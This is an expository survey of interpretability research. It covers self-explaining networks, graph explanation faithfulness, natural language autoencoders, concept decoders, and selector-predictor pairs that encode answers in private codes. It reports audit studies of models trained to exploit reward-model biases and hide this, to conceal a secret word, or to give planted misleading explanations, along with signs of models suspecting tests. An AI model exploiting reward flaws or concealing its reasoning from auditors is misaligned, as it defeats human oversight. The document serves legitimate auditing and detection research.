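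FLINT's interpreter agreed with its classifier on 93.2% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 31.5% for LIME, though LIME had no access to the hidden layers. Rudin's objection still applies to the other 6.8%. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee complete faithfulness, because the two networks differ in their final layers. They suggest that anyone who needs complete faithfulness can let the interpreter make the decisions. That would have lowered accuracy by half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and 3.7 points on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. They also report high agreement for interpreters fitted to frozen classifiers, so high agreement doesn't require joint training.

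### What the readable step leaves out

The main objection to these designs is that deep networks compute the quantities that go into the readable step. In a self-explaining neural network, the stability penalty doesn't prevent this. If the weight network returns the same weights for every input, ∇ₓf(x) equals θᵀJ(x) exactly and the penalty is zero, however complicated the concepts are. The concept network could then do the entire classification and pass on the result as "concepts". Only the reconstruction loss, the sparsity requirement and the small number of concepts discourage this.

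Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, tested how firmly the concepts are tied to what a person sees. Without changing a trained network's weights, they searched for small changes to an image that would alter its concepts but not the network's prediction. They could make the concepts of a handwritten 9 resemble those of a 2 while the network still predicted 9. Across the test set, the concepts of an altered image were typically closer to those of an image of a different digit than the concepts of unaltered images of the same digit are to each other. They found a similar result with a network that compares each image with 15 learned prototypes. An altered 2 was closest to a prototype of 0, but the network still classified it as a 2.

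These images were adversarial, and the displayed terms still added up to the output. But the weights for the altered 9 had hardly changed. If an image with the concepts of a 2 and the weights of a 9 is classified as a 9, the weights seem to determine the answer, and a person who reads only the concepts will predict the wrong digit. Zheng and colleagues propose training the concept network on such altered images, or adding a stability penalty for the concepts as well. People could also name the concepts in advance, as in concept bottleneck models, although those have problems with leakage.

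### Graph networks that explain themselves

Researchers have tested built-in explanations most thoroughly on graph neural networks, which classify things made of connected parts, such as molecules, where atoms are the graph's nodes and bonds are its edges. The most common self-explaining design trains a selector and a predictor together, as for text, but the selector picks out a small part of the graph.

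Self-explaining networks can in principle give more useful faithful explanations than ordinary networks. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, define a strictly faithful explanation as one where every change to the selected part of the graph affects the output and no change to the rest does. They prove that for ordinary graph networks of the most expressive kind, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph's classification is the whole graph. This explanation is useless because it is the same whatever the network has learned.

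In practice, the explanations that self-explainable networks give have often not been faithful. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) compared the explanations of several self-explainable graph neural networks, including some based on prototypes, with random pieces of the input graphs of the same size. In one dataset, each graph contains either a house shape or a five-node ring, and this shape alone determines the label. One prototype network classified every test graph correctly. It still got 99% right when the researchers removed its explanations from the graphs, but only half right when they removed random pieces, so the explanations had left out the parts that the network needed. A close variant did much better on the same graphs. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that these networks may be faithful to their prototypes, but that their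 explanations may lose accuracy when the networks translate a prototype back into nodes and edges.

Removal tests can also be unfair. If a molecule has two copies of a toxic group and the explanation shows only one, removing that copy doesn't change the prediction, because the other is still there. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that on some tasks, the smallest explanations that identify the class have zero faithfulness under a measure that requires them to be both necessary and sufficient. This defense doesn't apply to the network above, since each of its graphs has only one shape that matters.

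One cause of unfaithfulness is that the bottleneck lets through information it is supposed to block. Azzolin and colleagues point out that many selectors give each edge a score between 0 and 1 instead of removing the irrelevant ones, so those edges still contribute a little. Some selectors also pass the predictor their own internal representation of each node, which already contains information from its neighbours. When the researchers made networks compute the final answer only from the selected nodes, faithfulness improved in 10 of 15 cases. Forcing low scores to exactly zero helped one network on every dataset they tried, but another's accuracy on one task fell from 92% to 53%, because exact zeros make training difficult. Even a predictor that used only the selected part would not be enough, since changes to the unselected part can still make the selector choose differently.

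*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that a built-in explanation can hide how the model decides, even when the prediction depends entirely on that explanation. In the paper's example, every graph has some red and blue nodes, one green node and one violet node, and the label is "positive" if blue nodes outnumber red ones. The selector can count the red and blue nodes, then pick the violet node as the explanation for "positive" and the green one for "negative". The predictor, which sees only the chosen node, learns this convention and is always right, but the explanation reveals nothing about the counting. For five published designs, the paper proves that solutions of this kind can reach the best possible value of the training objective.

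They also found such solutions in networks trained in the normal way. One network was 98.9% accurate on the coloured graphs while highlighting green and violet nodes. On digits converted into graphs, the same design highlighted background pixels and was still 87% accurate, whereas another design correctly highlighted the digit. The researchers had chosen settings that favour small explanations, so the problem may be rarer with looser settings. But it can also be produced deliberately, for example by a bank that wants to hide its reliance on postcodes. When the researchers added a loss term that rewarded irrelevant explanations of their choosing, the networks learned to give those explanations almost perfectly in 11 of 12 combinations of design and dataset. Accuracy never fell by more than about two percentage points.

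Standard sufficiency tests often miss the deception. Given the green node alone, the network in the example counts no red or blue nodes, which it treats as a tie, so it outputs "negative", as it did for the full graph. Azzolin and colleagues therefore propose adding pieces of the graph back to the explanation in many combinations and rejecting the explanation if any combination changes the output. If the explanation is the violet node, adding the green node and three red ones but no blue ones changes the output from "positive" to "negative". With 50 attempts per explanation, this test rejected 48% to 100% of the planted explanations, depending on the dataset and design. Some older tests rejected almost none of them on certain datasets.

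The new test can reject a faithful explanation when one of the combinations looks unlike anything in the training data. It also can't detect when an explanation is padded with unnecessary parts of the input. On a set of film reviews converted into graphs, one design returned whole reviews as explanations, and the test rejected none of them.

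## The case for freezing the model and training two explainers as a pair

A self-explaining network has to be designed that way from the start, so this approach can't be applied to a language model that people already use. An activation oracle can read such a model, but it learns mainly from questions whose answers researchers already know, such as what a system prompt said. A third approach keeps the explained model frozen and trains two explainers together, one to describe an activation in words and one to rebuild it from the description. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried information about it. This training doesn't require anyone to know beforehand what the activation contains.

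### From an activation to text and back

The most developed version is the natural language autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The method starts with three copies of one language model, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). One copy, the explained model, stays frozen and supplies activations from one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through. Training turns the other two into the verbalizer and the reconstructor.

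The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for four or five snippets of text describing a vector. The program replaces the word vector at a placeholder in the prompt with the rescaled activation. The verbalizer then samples its description one token at a time, so the same activation can produce different descriptions.

The reconstructor is truncated at the layer the activation came from. It receives the description inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its state at the last token into a reconstruction of the activation. It is not given the activation itself or the text that the explained model was processing.

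With h for the activation, z for the description and R(z) for the reconstruction, the loss is

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²,

taken over activations from a large body of text and over the descriptions that the verbalizer writes. Both vectors are first scaled to length 1. The squared error then equals 2 − 2cos(h, R(z)), so it depends only on the angle between them and runs from 0 for a perfect match to 4 for opposite directions.

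Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always guessed h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance from h̄ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

### Training the pair

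Plain copies of the explained model make a poor starting point for the explainers. The verbalizer hasn't been trained on inputs where a middle-layer activation takes the place of a word, so it writes nonsense. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE went up.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and record the explained model's activation at the last token. They give each truncated passage to Claude Opus 4.5 and ask which features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. One passage, about a purge at the Korean court, breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos". In its summary, Claude notes that the dynasty's name needs completing and that the story is moving on to the next day's cabinet meeting. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor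 learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this training, the FVE is usually about 0.3 to 0.4.

Claude sees the passage but not the activation, so its summaries are guesses about what the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these summaries introduce unknown biases. The claim that the method needs no labels is therefore true only of the next stage, which does not use the summaries directly.

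In each step of that stage, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of every activation in a batch. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original activations from these descriptions. The verbalizer can't learn this way because its output is a series of discrete word choices, so gradients can't pass back through the text.

The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning instead, with −‖h − R(z)‖² as its reward. The team trained the NLAs it released for open models with the GRPO algorithm, which compares descriptions of the same activation with one another. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the average error is 0.2. Training then makes the first description more likely and the last less likely, and has little effect on the other two.

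In practice the reward is the negative logarithm of the error, and the verbalizer also pays a penalty,

β · D(V ‖ V₀),

where V is the current verbalizer and V₀ is the verbalizer as it stood after the warm start. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far V's probabilities for each next token have moved from V₀'s, and β sets how much this counts. A string of random symbols would be very improbable under V₀, so the verbalizer would need a large gain in accuracy to make it worthwhile. The descriptions do keep the style of Claude's summaries, with short paragraphs under topic headings.

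"Joint training" has a loose meaning here. Both models learn from the same batch, but no gradient passes from one to the other, and the verbalizer's update treats the reconstructor as a fixed scorer. They adapt to each other over many steps because each trains against the other's current version.

FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Training runs can be short. For example, the Qwen3-8B baseline in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trained for 500 steps, with eight descriptions per activation.

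### The advantages claimed for it

Because the explained model is frozen, it cannot adapt to its explainers. If a private code develops, it will be between the verbalizer and the reconstructor.

There is further evidence that such explainers can still read a model after light fine-tuning. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied four of the released NLAs to fine-tuned versions of the models they were trained on. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. They also subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and gave the verbalizer the difference. When the fine-tuning had taught a model to conceal a secret word, the descriptions named the word in most cases. The NLAs did less well on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour a model can pick up from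 narrow harmful training. There they beat a method that uses only the model's outputs, but not the best methods for comparing two models.

The most distinctive advantage is that investigators don't have to ask a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that investigators start an audit with only a vague idea of why a model did something odd, and an oracle can't help until they turn that idea into a question. The oracle can also guess an answer from the question itself. If an investigator asks whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, "yes" is a plausible reply whatever the activation contains. The verbalizer gets the same prompt every time, so an unexpected mention of Russian is better evidence. Its output still isn't wholly unprompted, because the warm start trained it to mention certain sorts of things.

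None of this ensures that the descriptions are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that nothing in the objective requires a description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, adds that the loss compares each reconstruction with a single activation, so it doesn't reward a description for ruling out false alternatives. The case for NLAs therefore depends on their results in practice.

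### What auditors have found with NLAs

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the only obvious cue in the prompt was the word "vodka". The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at five such conversations, each with a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language well before the model used it, and they rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

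This led them to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is their most convincing case because the discovery didn't depend on trusting the NLA, though someone might have guessed the cause from the conversations alone.

Another test changes a description to see whether the model's behaviour follows. The prompt is the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description already mentioned rabbits. The researchers rewrote it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the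 results, and added it to the model's activation h at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Only about half of the attempts succeeded, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and added the resulting vector. This produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did, although the edit did not name any number. This is better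 evidence that the description had captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The largest test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave. Its training data included invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. It then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of the odd behaviour, which was that the model was knowingly exploiting documented flaws in reward models.

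According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the cause in 12% to 15% of runs. Without an NLA, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders trained on generic text did not reliably help. The NLA also improved the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. It made no difference to agents that could search only the pretraining data, because they quickly found the invented documents there.

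An advantage of at least four to one is substantial, even though most audits still failed. But it may have depended heavily on the choice of layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained this NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model named some of its individual biases but did not mention reward models. An auditor without that earlier work might well have chosen the later layer.

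It is also unclear how much the verbalizer read from the activations. The NLA's training text left out the invented documents, but both of its parts started as copies of the misbehaving model, so their weights already contained some information about those documents. A verbalizer could answer from its own training, as an oracle can. This hardly matters to an auditor who only wants a lead, because the auditor can check it, but it weakens the result as evidence of faithfulness.

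Anthropic has also used NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the NLAs' descriptions showed such signs 16% of the time, although Claude never voiced suspicion. The signs also appeared on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations on Claude's website. Nobody can observe the suspicion directly, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare one situation with another.

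### What it costs

After the warm start, training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B, a model with 27 billion weights, took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Those nearly 600 GPU-hours raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Training the activation oracle for a model with 8 billion weights took about ten GPU-hours.

Reading activations also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each one. Reading every activation in a 10,000-token conversation would generate about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read conversations much longer than that. They also rule out applying NLAs to every token while a model is training, though probes or sparse autoencoders might need little enough compute to do this.

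Simpler training may provide some of the same benefit. Verbalizers fine-tuned to answer questions became activation oracles that did better than an oracle trained on the questions alone. But so did oracles that had first learned a simpler task, reproducing up to 50 of the tokens that came before an activation, and these were often about as good as the ones that started as verbalizers. Sometimes a verbalizer taken straight from the warm start made a better oracle than one that had gone through reinforcement learning. Training with a reconstructor therefore doesn't seem necessary for learning to read activations in general, though it does specifically teach a verbalizer to describe them unprompted.

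### Independent versions and an early objection

Chalnev (2026) independently arrived at almost the same design in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. The name comes from translation, where a sentence translated into another language and back should end up close to the original. Chalnev's verbalizer and reconstructor are both adapters on Qwen3-8B, and the verbalizer follows the design of Karvonen and colleagues' oracles. The warm start uses about 50,000 examples of question answering and of predicting nearby tokens, with no summaries from Claude. Reinforcement learning then runs for 4,000 steps, with four descriptions per activation and a penalty for drifting from the original language model.

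The reconstructions reached a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals, which is not comparable to an FVE of 0.8. For vectors of length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.8 means a squared error of 0.4. If the average squared distance from the mean were 0.5, as in the earlier example, the FVE would be 0.2.

A description was nevertheless specific enough to pick out its own activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, though its details were less exact. When the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, the description had Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev also had GPT-5 answer simple questions about a text from the description of its last activation, and compared the answers with those of linear probes. The descriptions gave 72.5% accuracy on whether a film review was positive, compared with 88.5% for the probe. They gave 91.5% accuracy on whether a news story was about sport,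 compared with 94.2% for the probe.

The pair did worse on arithmetic. For sums with two-digit answers, no description gave the right answer, but a probe on the same activations identified the first digit every time. The pair had not learned to put that information into words, perhaps because one digit changes an activation's direction so little that mentioning it barely raises the reward. Chalnev, too, recommends a probe to anyone who knows in advance what to ask.

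The idea predates both versions by a few years. In 2023, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar architecture, which they called a Consistency Lens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge their proposal.

An objection to such designs also came early, in a forum discussion from the GPT-3 era. Someone had proposed training an explainer to help a second model learn a task that a first model could already do. A commenter asked why the explainer wouldn't just copy the first model's internal vector into its message. The commenter conceded that starting from a pretrained language model might make ordinary words the easiest way to communicate, but said the training itself would reward copying rather than explanation. The proposer suggested testing the second model on new tasks without the explanation, so that handing over the answers would gain little. An NLA has no such test, because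 its reconstructor always has the description.

Writing the message in words doesn't make copying impossible. A 500-token message from a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens can carry up to 8,500 bits, or about two bits for each of the 4,096 numbers in a Llama 3.1 8B activation. If those numbers follow independent bell curves, two bits each are enough in theory for an FVE above 0.9, higher than any of the NLAs reached with readable text. Reinforcement learning would be unlikely to find such an efficient code, but the main obstacles to copying are the warm start and the penalty, not the message's length. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough training would probably end in an unreadable code, though they have not seen this since introducing the warm start.

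### Predicting text through a list of concepts

A pair can also learn from a signal other than reconstruction. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, train an encoder and a decoder on activations from a frozen Llama 3.1 8B. The encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 concepts, each a direction in activation space. For an activation a, it computes

a′ = W′ · TopK(Wa + b),

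where W, W′ and b are learned weights and TopK sets all but the 16 largest entries to zero. The decoder, a copy of the explained model with a trainable adapter, receives a′ and never the activation itself.

To train them, Huang and colleagues divide a piece of web text into three parts of 16 tokens. The explained model reads the first two parts, and the encoder turns its activations from the middle part into concepts. The decoder then has to predict the third part, s₁ to s₁₆, from those concepts and whatever tokens of the third part have already appeared. The loss is

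−Σ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, concepts),

which is small when the decoder gives the correct tokens a high probability. The whole path consists of numbers, so the gradient passes from the decoder back into the encoder and no reinforcement learning is needed.

An NLA's reward depends on everything that affects an activation's direction, whether or not it matters to what comes next, while the concept decoder's loss depends only on what helps predict the next few words. This is closer to the model's behaviour but not identical to it, because the decoder is trained to predict the actual text rather than what the explained model would have predicted. Huang and colleagues also tried using the explained model's predictions as the target, with slightly worse results.

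Huang and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the explained model assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor its concepts to the answer. On attributes held out from training, the decoder eventually did as well as a LatentQA decoder that read the full activations. When they replaced the encoder with a frozen sparse autoencoder and trained only the decoder, the decoder performed poorly. This is direct evidence that training the encoder and decoder together can help.

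The researchers also tested the decoder on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful instructions. When the prompt presented the instructions as part of a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action half the time, while every other method did so less than 30% of the time. On another type of jailbreak, the decoder's success rate more than tripled when they gave it the activations directly instead of through the concept list, so the list had been leaving out important information.

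In return, users can check an answer against the concepts behind it. A separate program labels each concept based on the passages that activate it most. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts. The label also covered full stops and references to future events, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The evidence is stronger for a second example, in which Llama often judges 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. When asked what the model was considering, the decoder sometimes mentioned dates. Date concepts were active in more than 90% of these cases, and earlier researchers had corrected the error by suppressing neurons related to dates.

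Joint training did not make the concepts easier to read than those of a sparse autoencoder. With little training data, the jointly trained concepts scored higher on an automated test of how well their labels predicted their activity. Their scores levelled off at around 100 million tokens, and by then sparse autoencoders with 50 active concepts scored higher. When Huang and colleagues injected a known concept into the explained model, the sparse autoencoder's labels were also more often directly relevant to that concept.

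## Do a selector and a predictor trained together invent a private code?

Private codes are easiest to study when the explanation is an extract from the input. Researchers can compare the extract with the words people would mark, and they can give it to another model to see whether that model gives the same answer. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the standard design. A selector reads a text and marks some of its words, and a predictor classifies the text from the marked words alone. Training updates the weights of both. The extract is supposed to explain the answers of the pair as a whole, so there is no separate explained model.

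Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024) restate the loss in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*. For a text x with label y, the selector outputs a mask m, which is 1 for each selected word and 0 for the others. With f for the predictor, training minimises the average of

L(f(m ⊙ x), y) + λ₁ Σ mᵢ + λ₂ Σ |mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁|,

where m ⊙ x is the text with the unselected words blanked out. L measures the prediction error, the first sum counts the selected words, and the second counts the places where a selection starts or stops. In "The foam vanished and the taste was awful", selecting "taste was awful" gives sums of 3 and 1. Selecting "foam", "taste" and "awful" gives 3 and 5, so the loss favours the unbroken phrase.

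Nobody has to mark the evidence in the training texts, and the predictor can't use a word that the selector left out. Lei and colleagues reached a precision of up to 96% in picking the right words, according to the thesis *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025). But the predictor can also learn from the selector's choice of words, regardless of what the words mean, and nothing in the loss discourages this.

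### How the choice of words can carry the answer

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two classes. The selector works out the label from the full text, then selects only the first word if the label is 0 and only the last word if it is 1. The predictor only has to detect which end of the text still has a word. The extract is as short as possible and the accuracy is perfect, but the extract explains nothing. Holvoet, drawing on Jacovi and Goldberg, lists other possible signals, such as the number of selected words, or selecting full stops for one class and commas for the other.

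Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the joint loss can be lower for such codes than for genuine extracts. Their first lemma assumes that the input determines the label without noise, that there are at least as many input features as classes, and that the penalty grows with each feature selected. Under these assumptions, a jointly trained pair at its optimum selects at most one feature per input.

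The proof relies on the fact that, with D features, D different masks select exactly one feature. If there are no more than D classes, the selector can assign a different feature to each class, and the predictor can recover the class from the selected feature's position alone. Together they make no errors, so selecting a second feature would add to the penalty without improving the predictions.

MNIST's images of handwritten digits have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the position of one selected pixel can carry log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits. Identifying one of ten digits takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Another lemma extends the argument to uncertain labels. There are 307,721 ways to select at most two pixels, and each can represent a different set of class probabilities, so the selector could also encode its uncertainty about the digit.

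Jethani and colleagues found such a code in practice with L2X, a published method that trains a selector and a predictor together. Given a single pixel from each image of a digit, L2X's predictor was 96.0% accurate, compared with 97.8% for a model given the whole image. No single pixel identifies a digit, so the selector must have classified the digit and encoded the result in its choice of pixel.

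The same fact limits what the experiment shows, because no honest extract could have worked with a budget of one pixel. The researchers tried budgets from 1 to 200 pixels and kept the smallest one whose accuracy stayed within 5% of the full-image model, a rule that favours codes. The lemma also depends on the form of the penalty. Many later systems penalise deviations from a target, such as 10% of the words, instead of every word selected. A code then incurs the same penalty as an honest extract of the same length.

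### How a deciding feature can go missing

A pair can also leave out an important feature while selecting others that the predictor really uses. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain, using data that include troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, heart imaging is the best guide to the patient's chances of survival. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more informative.

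Suppose the selector uses the troponin level to choose whether to pass on the heart imaging or the X-ray. The input it receives shows the predictor which rule to apply, so the predictor doesn't need the troponin level. The second lemma generalises this to any label computed by a decision tree whose endpoints use different sets of features. At the optimum, the pair omits every feature that is used only to choose a branch. A doctor reading the explanation would see the heart imaging but not learn that the troponin result had made it relevant.

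Jethani and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets with eleven features, one of which determined which of two formulas produced the label. Three jointly trained methods selected that feature for between 24% and 62% of inputs, although the lemma implies that they should never select it. The researchers attribute the difference to incomplete training in one method and a generous feature budget in another. Incomplete training therefore made the explanations better than the loss required, but developers cannot rely on this.

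### Getting stuck on a poor choice

Extracts can be bad without containing a code. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) describes another failure, which it calls interlocking, in which the selector and the predictor settle early on a poor choice and each then keeps the other from switching to a better one. In its example, a text has two sentences, and the first is the better evidence. But early in training the selector happens to pick the second, and the predictor learns to read only that one.

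The paper illustrates the trap with the following losses.

| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The pair starts in the bottom right, with a loss of 2. The loss rises to 10 if only the selector changes and to 20 if only the predictor changes. Both would have to change to reach the loss of 1.

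Moving the selector gradually from sentence 2 to sentence 1 doesn't help. Let p be the probability that it picks sentence 1. A predictor fitted to sentence 1 has an expected loss of p + 20(1 − p), and one fitted to sentence 2 has 10p + 2(1 − p). Even if training always used the better of these two predictors, the loss would rise from 2 at p = 0 to about 7.3 at p = 2/3 before falling to 1 at p = 1. The paper proves that the loss always has this general shape. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is a straight line in the selection probabilities, and taking the lowest of many straight lines at each point gives a concave curve, which has its minima at the ends.

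To provoke interlocking, the researchers added a comma or a full stop to the start of each beer review, with the choice of mark correlated with the label but not determined by it. At a correlation setting of 0.75, an ordinary pair trained to judge the beer's palate (how it feels in the mouth) selected the first sentence of every test review. The pair was still 80.0% accurate, although people had marked evidence about the palate in that sentence in only 0.2% of reviews.

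That extract was poor, but it wasn't necessarily unfaithful, since the predictor may have used the punctuation or the words around it. In a code, the choice of what to extract carries the information, so another model that reads the extract will find little in it. An interlocked extract can contain real clues, though weaker ones than those elsewhere in the text.

The paper's remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that reads the whole text, with each word weighted by its probability of selection. This predictor can therefore learn even from sentences that the selector rarely picks. In the punctuation test, A2R cut the share of first-sentence selections from 100% to 22%. But when the ordinary predictor had first trained for 20 rounds on opening sentences alone, A2R also failed, selecting the first sentence 97% of the time.

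### Testing an extract on a reader that doesn't know the code

The predictor can be highly accurate whether the selector gives it real evidence or a code, so testing for a code requires a reader other than the predictor. A model trained on complete inputs is a poor choice because extracts are unlike its training data. A new model trained on the selector's extracts is no better, because it can learn the code.

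Jethani and colleagues propose a judge called EVAL-X, which trains on inputs where a coin flip determines whether each feature is shown or hidden. The flips don't depend on the input, so the pattern of hidden features carries no information about the label, and EVAL-X has to learn from the visible features. The researchers prove that a perfectly trained EVAL-X outputs the true probability of each label given any subset of features.

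On MNIST, they compared L2X with INVASE, another published joint-training method, and with two methods of their own. BASE-X trains its selector and predictor jointly, while REAL-X trains its predictor on images with random parts hidden, as EVAL-X does.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy when EVAL-X reads the extracts |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
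| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Holvoet later defined a model's degree of unfaithfulness as the difference between two such accuracies. With EVAL-X as the second reader, the difference is 84.6 percentage points for L2X and 7.1 for REAL-X. Holvoet also accepts a model trained on complete texts as the second reader, but such a model has never seen an extract, so it may fail even on one that contains no private code.

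EVAL-X has a milder form of the same problem. Its training keeps each of an image's 784 pixels with probability one half, so nearly every training input shows between 350 and 430 pixels, and EVAL-X is not trained on inputs with only one pixel or a handful. This hardly matters for L2X, since even a perfect evaluator could not identify a digit from one pixel. It matters more for INVASE, which selected much the same pixels whatever the digit was. A selection that varies so little can't encode much about the digit, so part of INVASE's 43-point gap may reflect EVAL-X's limitations rather than a code.

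Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on the artificial data by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets of the eleven features. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores than these models, but REAL-X ranked first on every dataset under both methods. There is no comparable check for images, and the proof assumes perfect training, so it doesn't guarantee that an imperfect EVAL-X will detect every code.

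### How often codes appear without help

Researchers have often planted a code to see whether training removes it. In *FR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) first trained a selector alone to include or omit the first word of a beer review depending on the label. They then trained it jointly with a new predictor and compared its extracts with the words that people had marked as evidence about the beer's palate. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of the extract that people had marked with the share of the marked words that the extract included. A perfect match scores 100.

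Without a planted code, the pair had an F1 of 65.5 and an accuracy of 90.0%. F1 ended at 43.9 when the first word initially signalled the label with 63% accuracy, and at 8.8 when it initially did so with 76% accuracy. The pair's accuracy was about 87% in both cases and never fell below 83.9% in the runs between them, so a developer who watched only accuracy would hardly have noticed the drop in F1.

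Joint training therefore doesn't reliably remove a code that is already there, even when a more accurate honest solution exists. It is less clear what the final pair was doing. Its accuracy rose well above the planted signal's initial 76%, so training may have improved the signal. The predictor may also have used praise or criticism of other aspects of the beer, which often goes with a good or bad palate. The low overlap with human marks fits both explanations.

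The best evidence that this kind of model can fail without anyone setting it up to fail comes from chest X-rays. Jethani and colleagues trained the methods to detect an enlarged heart in images where about half the patients had one. All three jointly trained methods were at least 73% accurate with their own predictors, but EVAL-X was 52% to 54% accurate on their extracts, close to guessing. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' extracts for 50 X-rays by how well they supported a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the jointly trained methods ranged from 2.29 to 3.57. Here too, the researchers had chosen the smallest extracts that kept accuracy high.

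Ordinary joint training on text often gives much better results. In the interlocking paper's main experiments, it reached F1 scores of 72.8, 65.9 and 51.0 on three aspects of beer. The selector could not have achieved these scores if it had mostly been sending commas. Yu and colleagues also suggest that codes were less likely in earlier work because the models predicted numerical ratings, which give the selector more feedback than two classes do. Individual failures still occur. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the selector extracted only a dash from a negative review, and the predictor correctly answered "negative".

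Stronger selectors seem to make the problem worse. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared selectors built on BERT, a pretrained language model, with small recurrent networks that read a text word by word. On beer aroma, plain joint training had an F1 of 32.0 with BERT and 41.8 with a one-layer recurrent network. Yuan and colleagues attribute the gap to BERT's last layers, where the vectors for different words become very similar because each has absorbed so much of its context. The selector then separates evidence from filler poorly, while the predictor is powerful enough to get the right answer from either.

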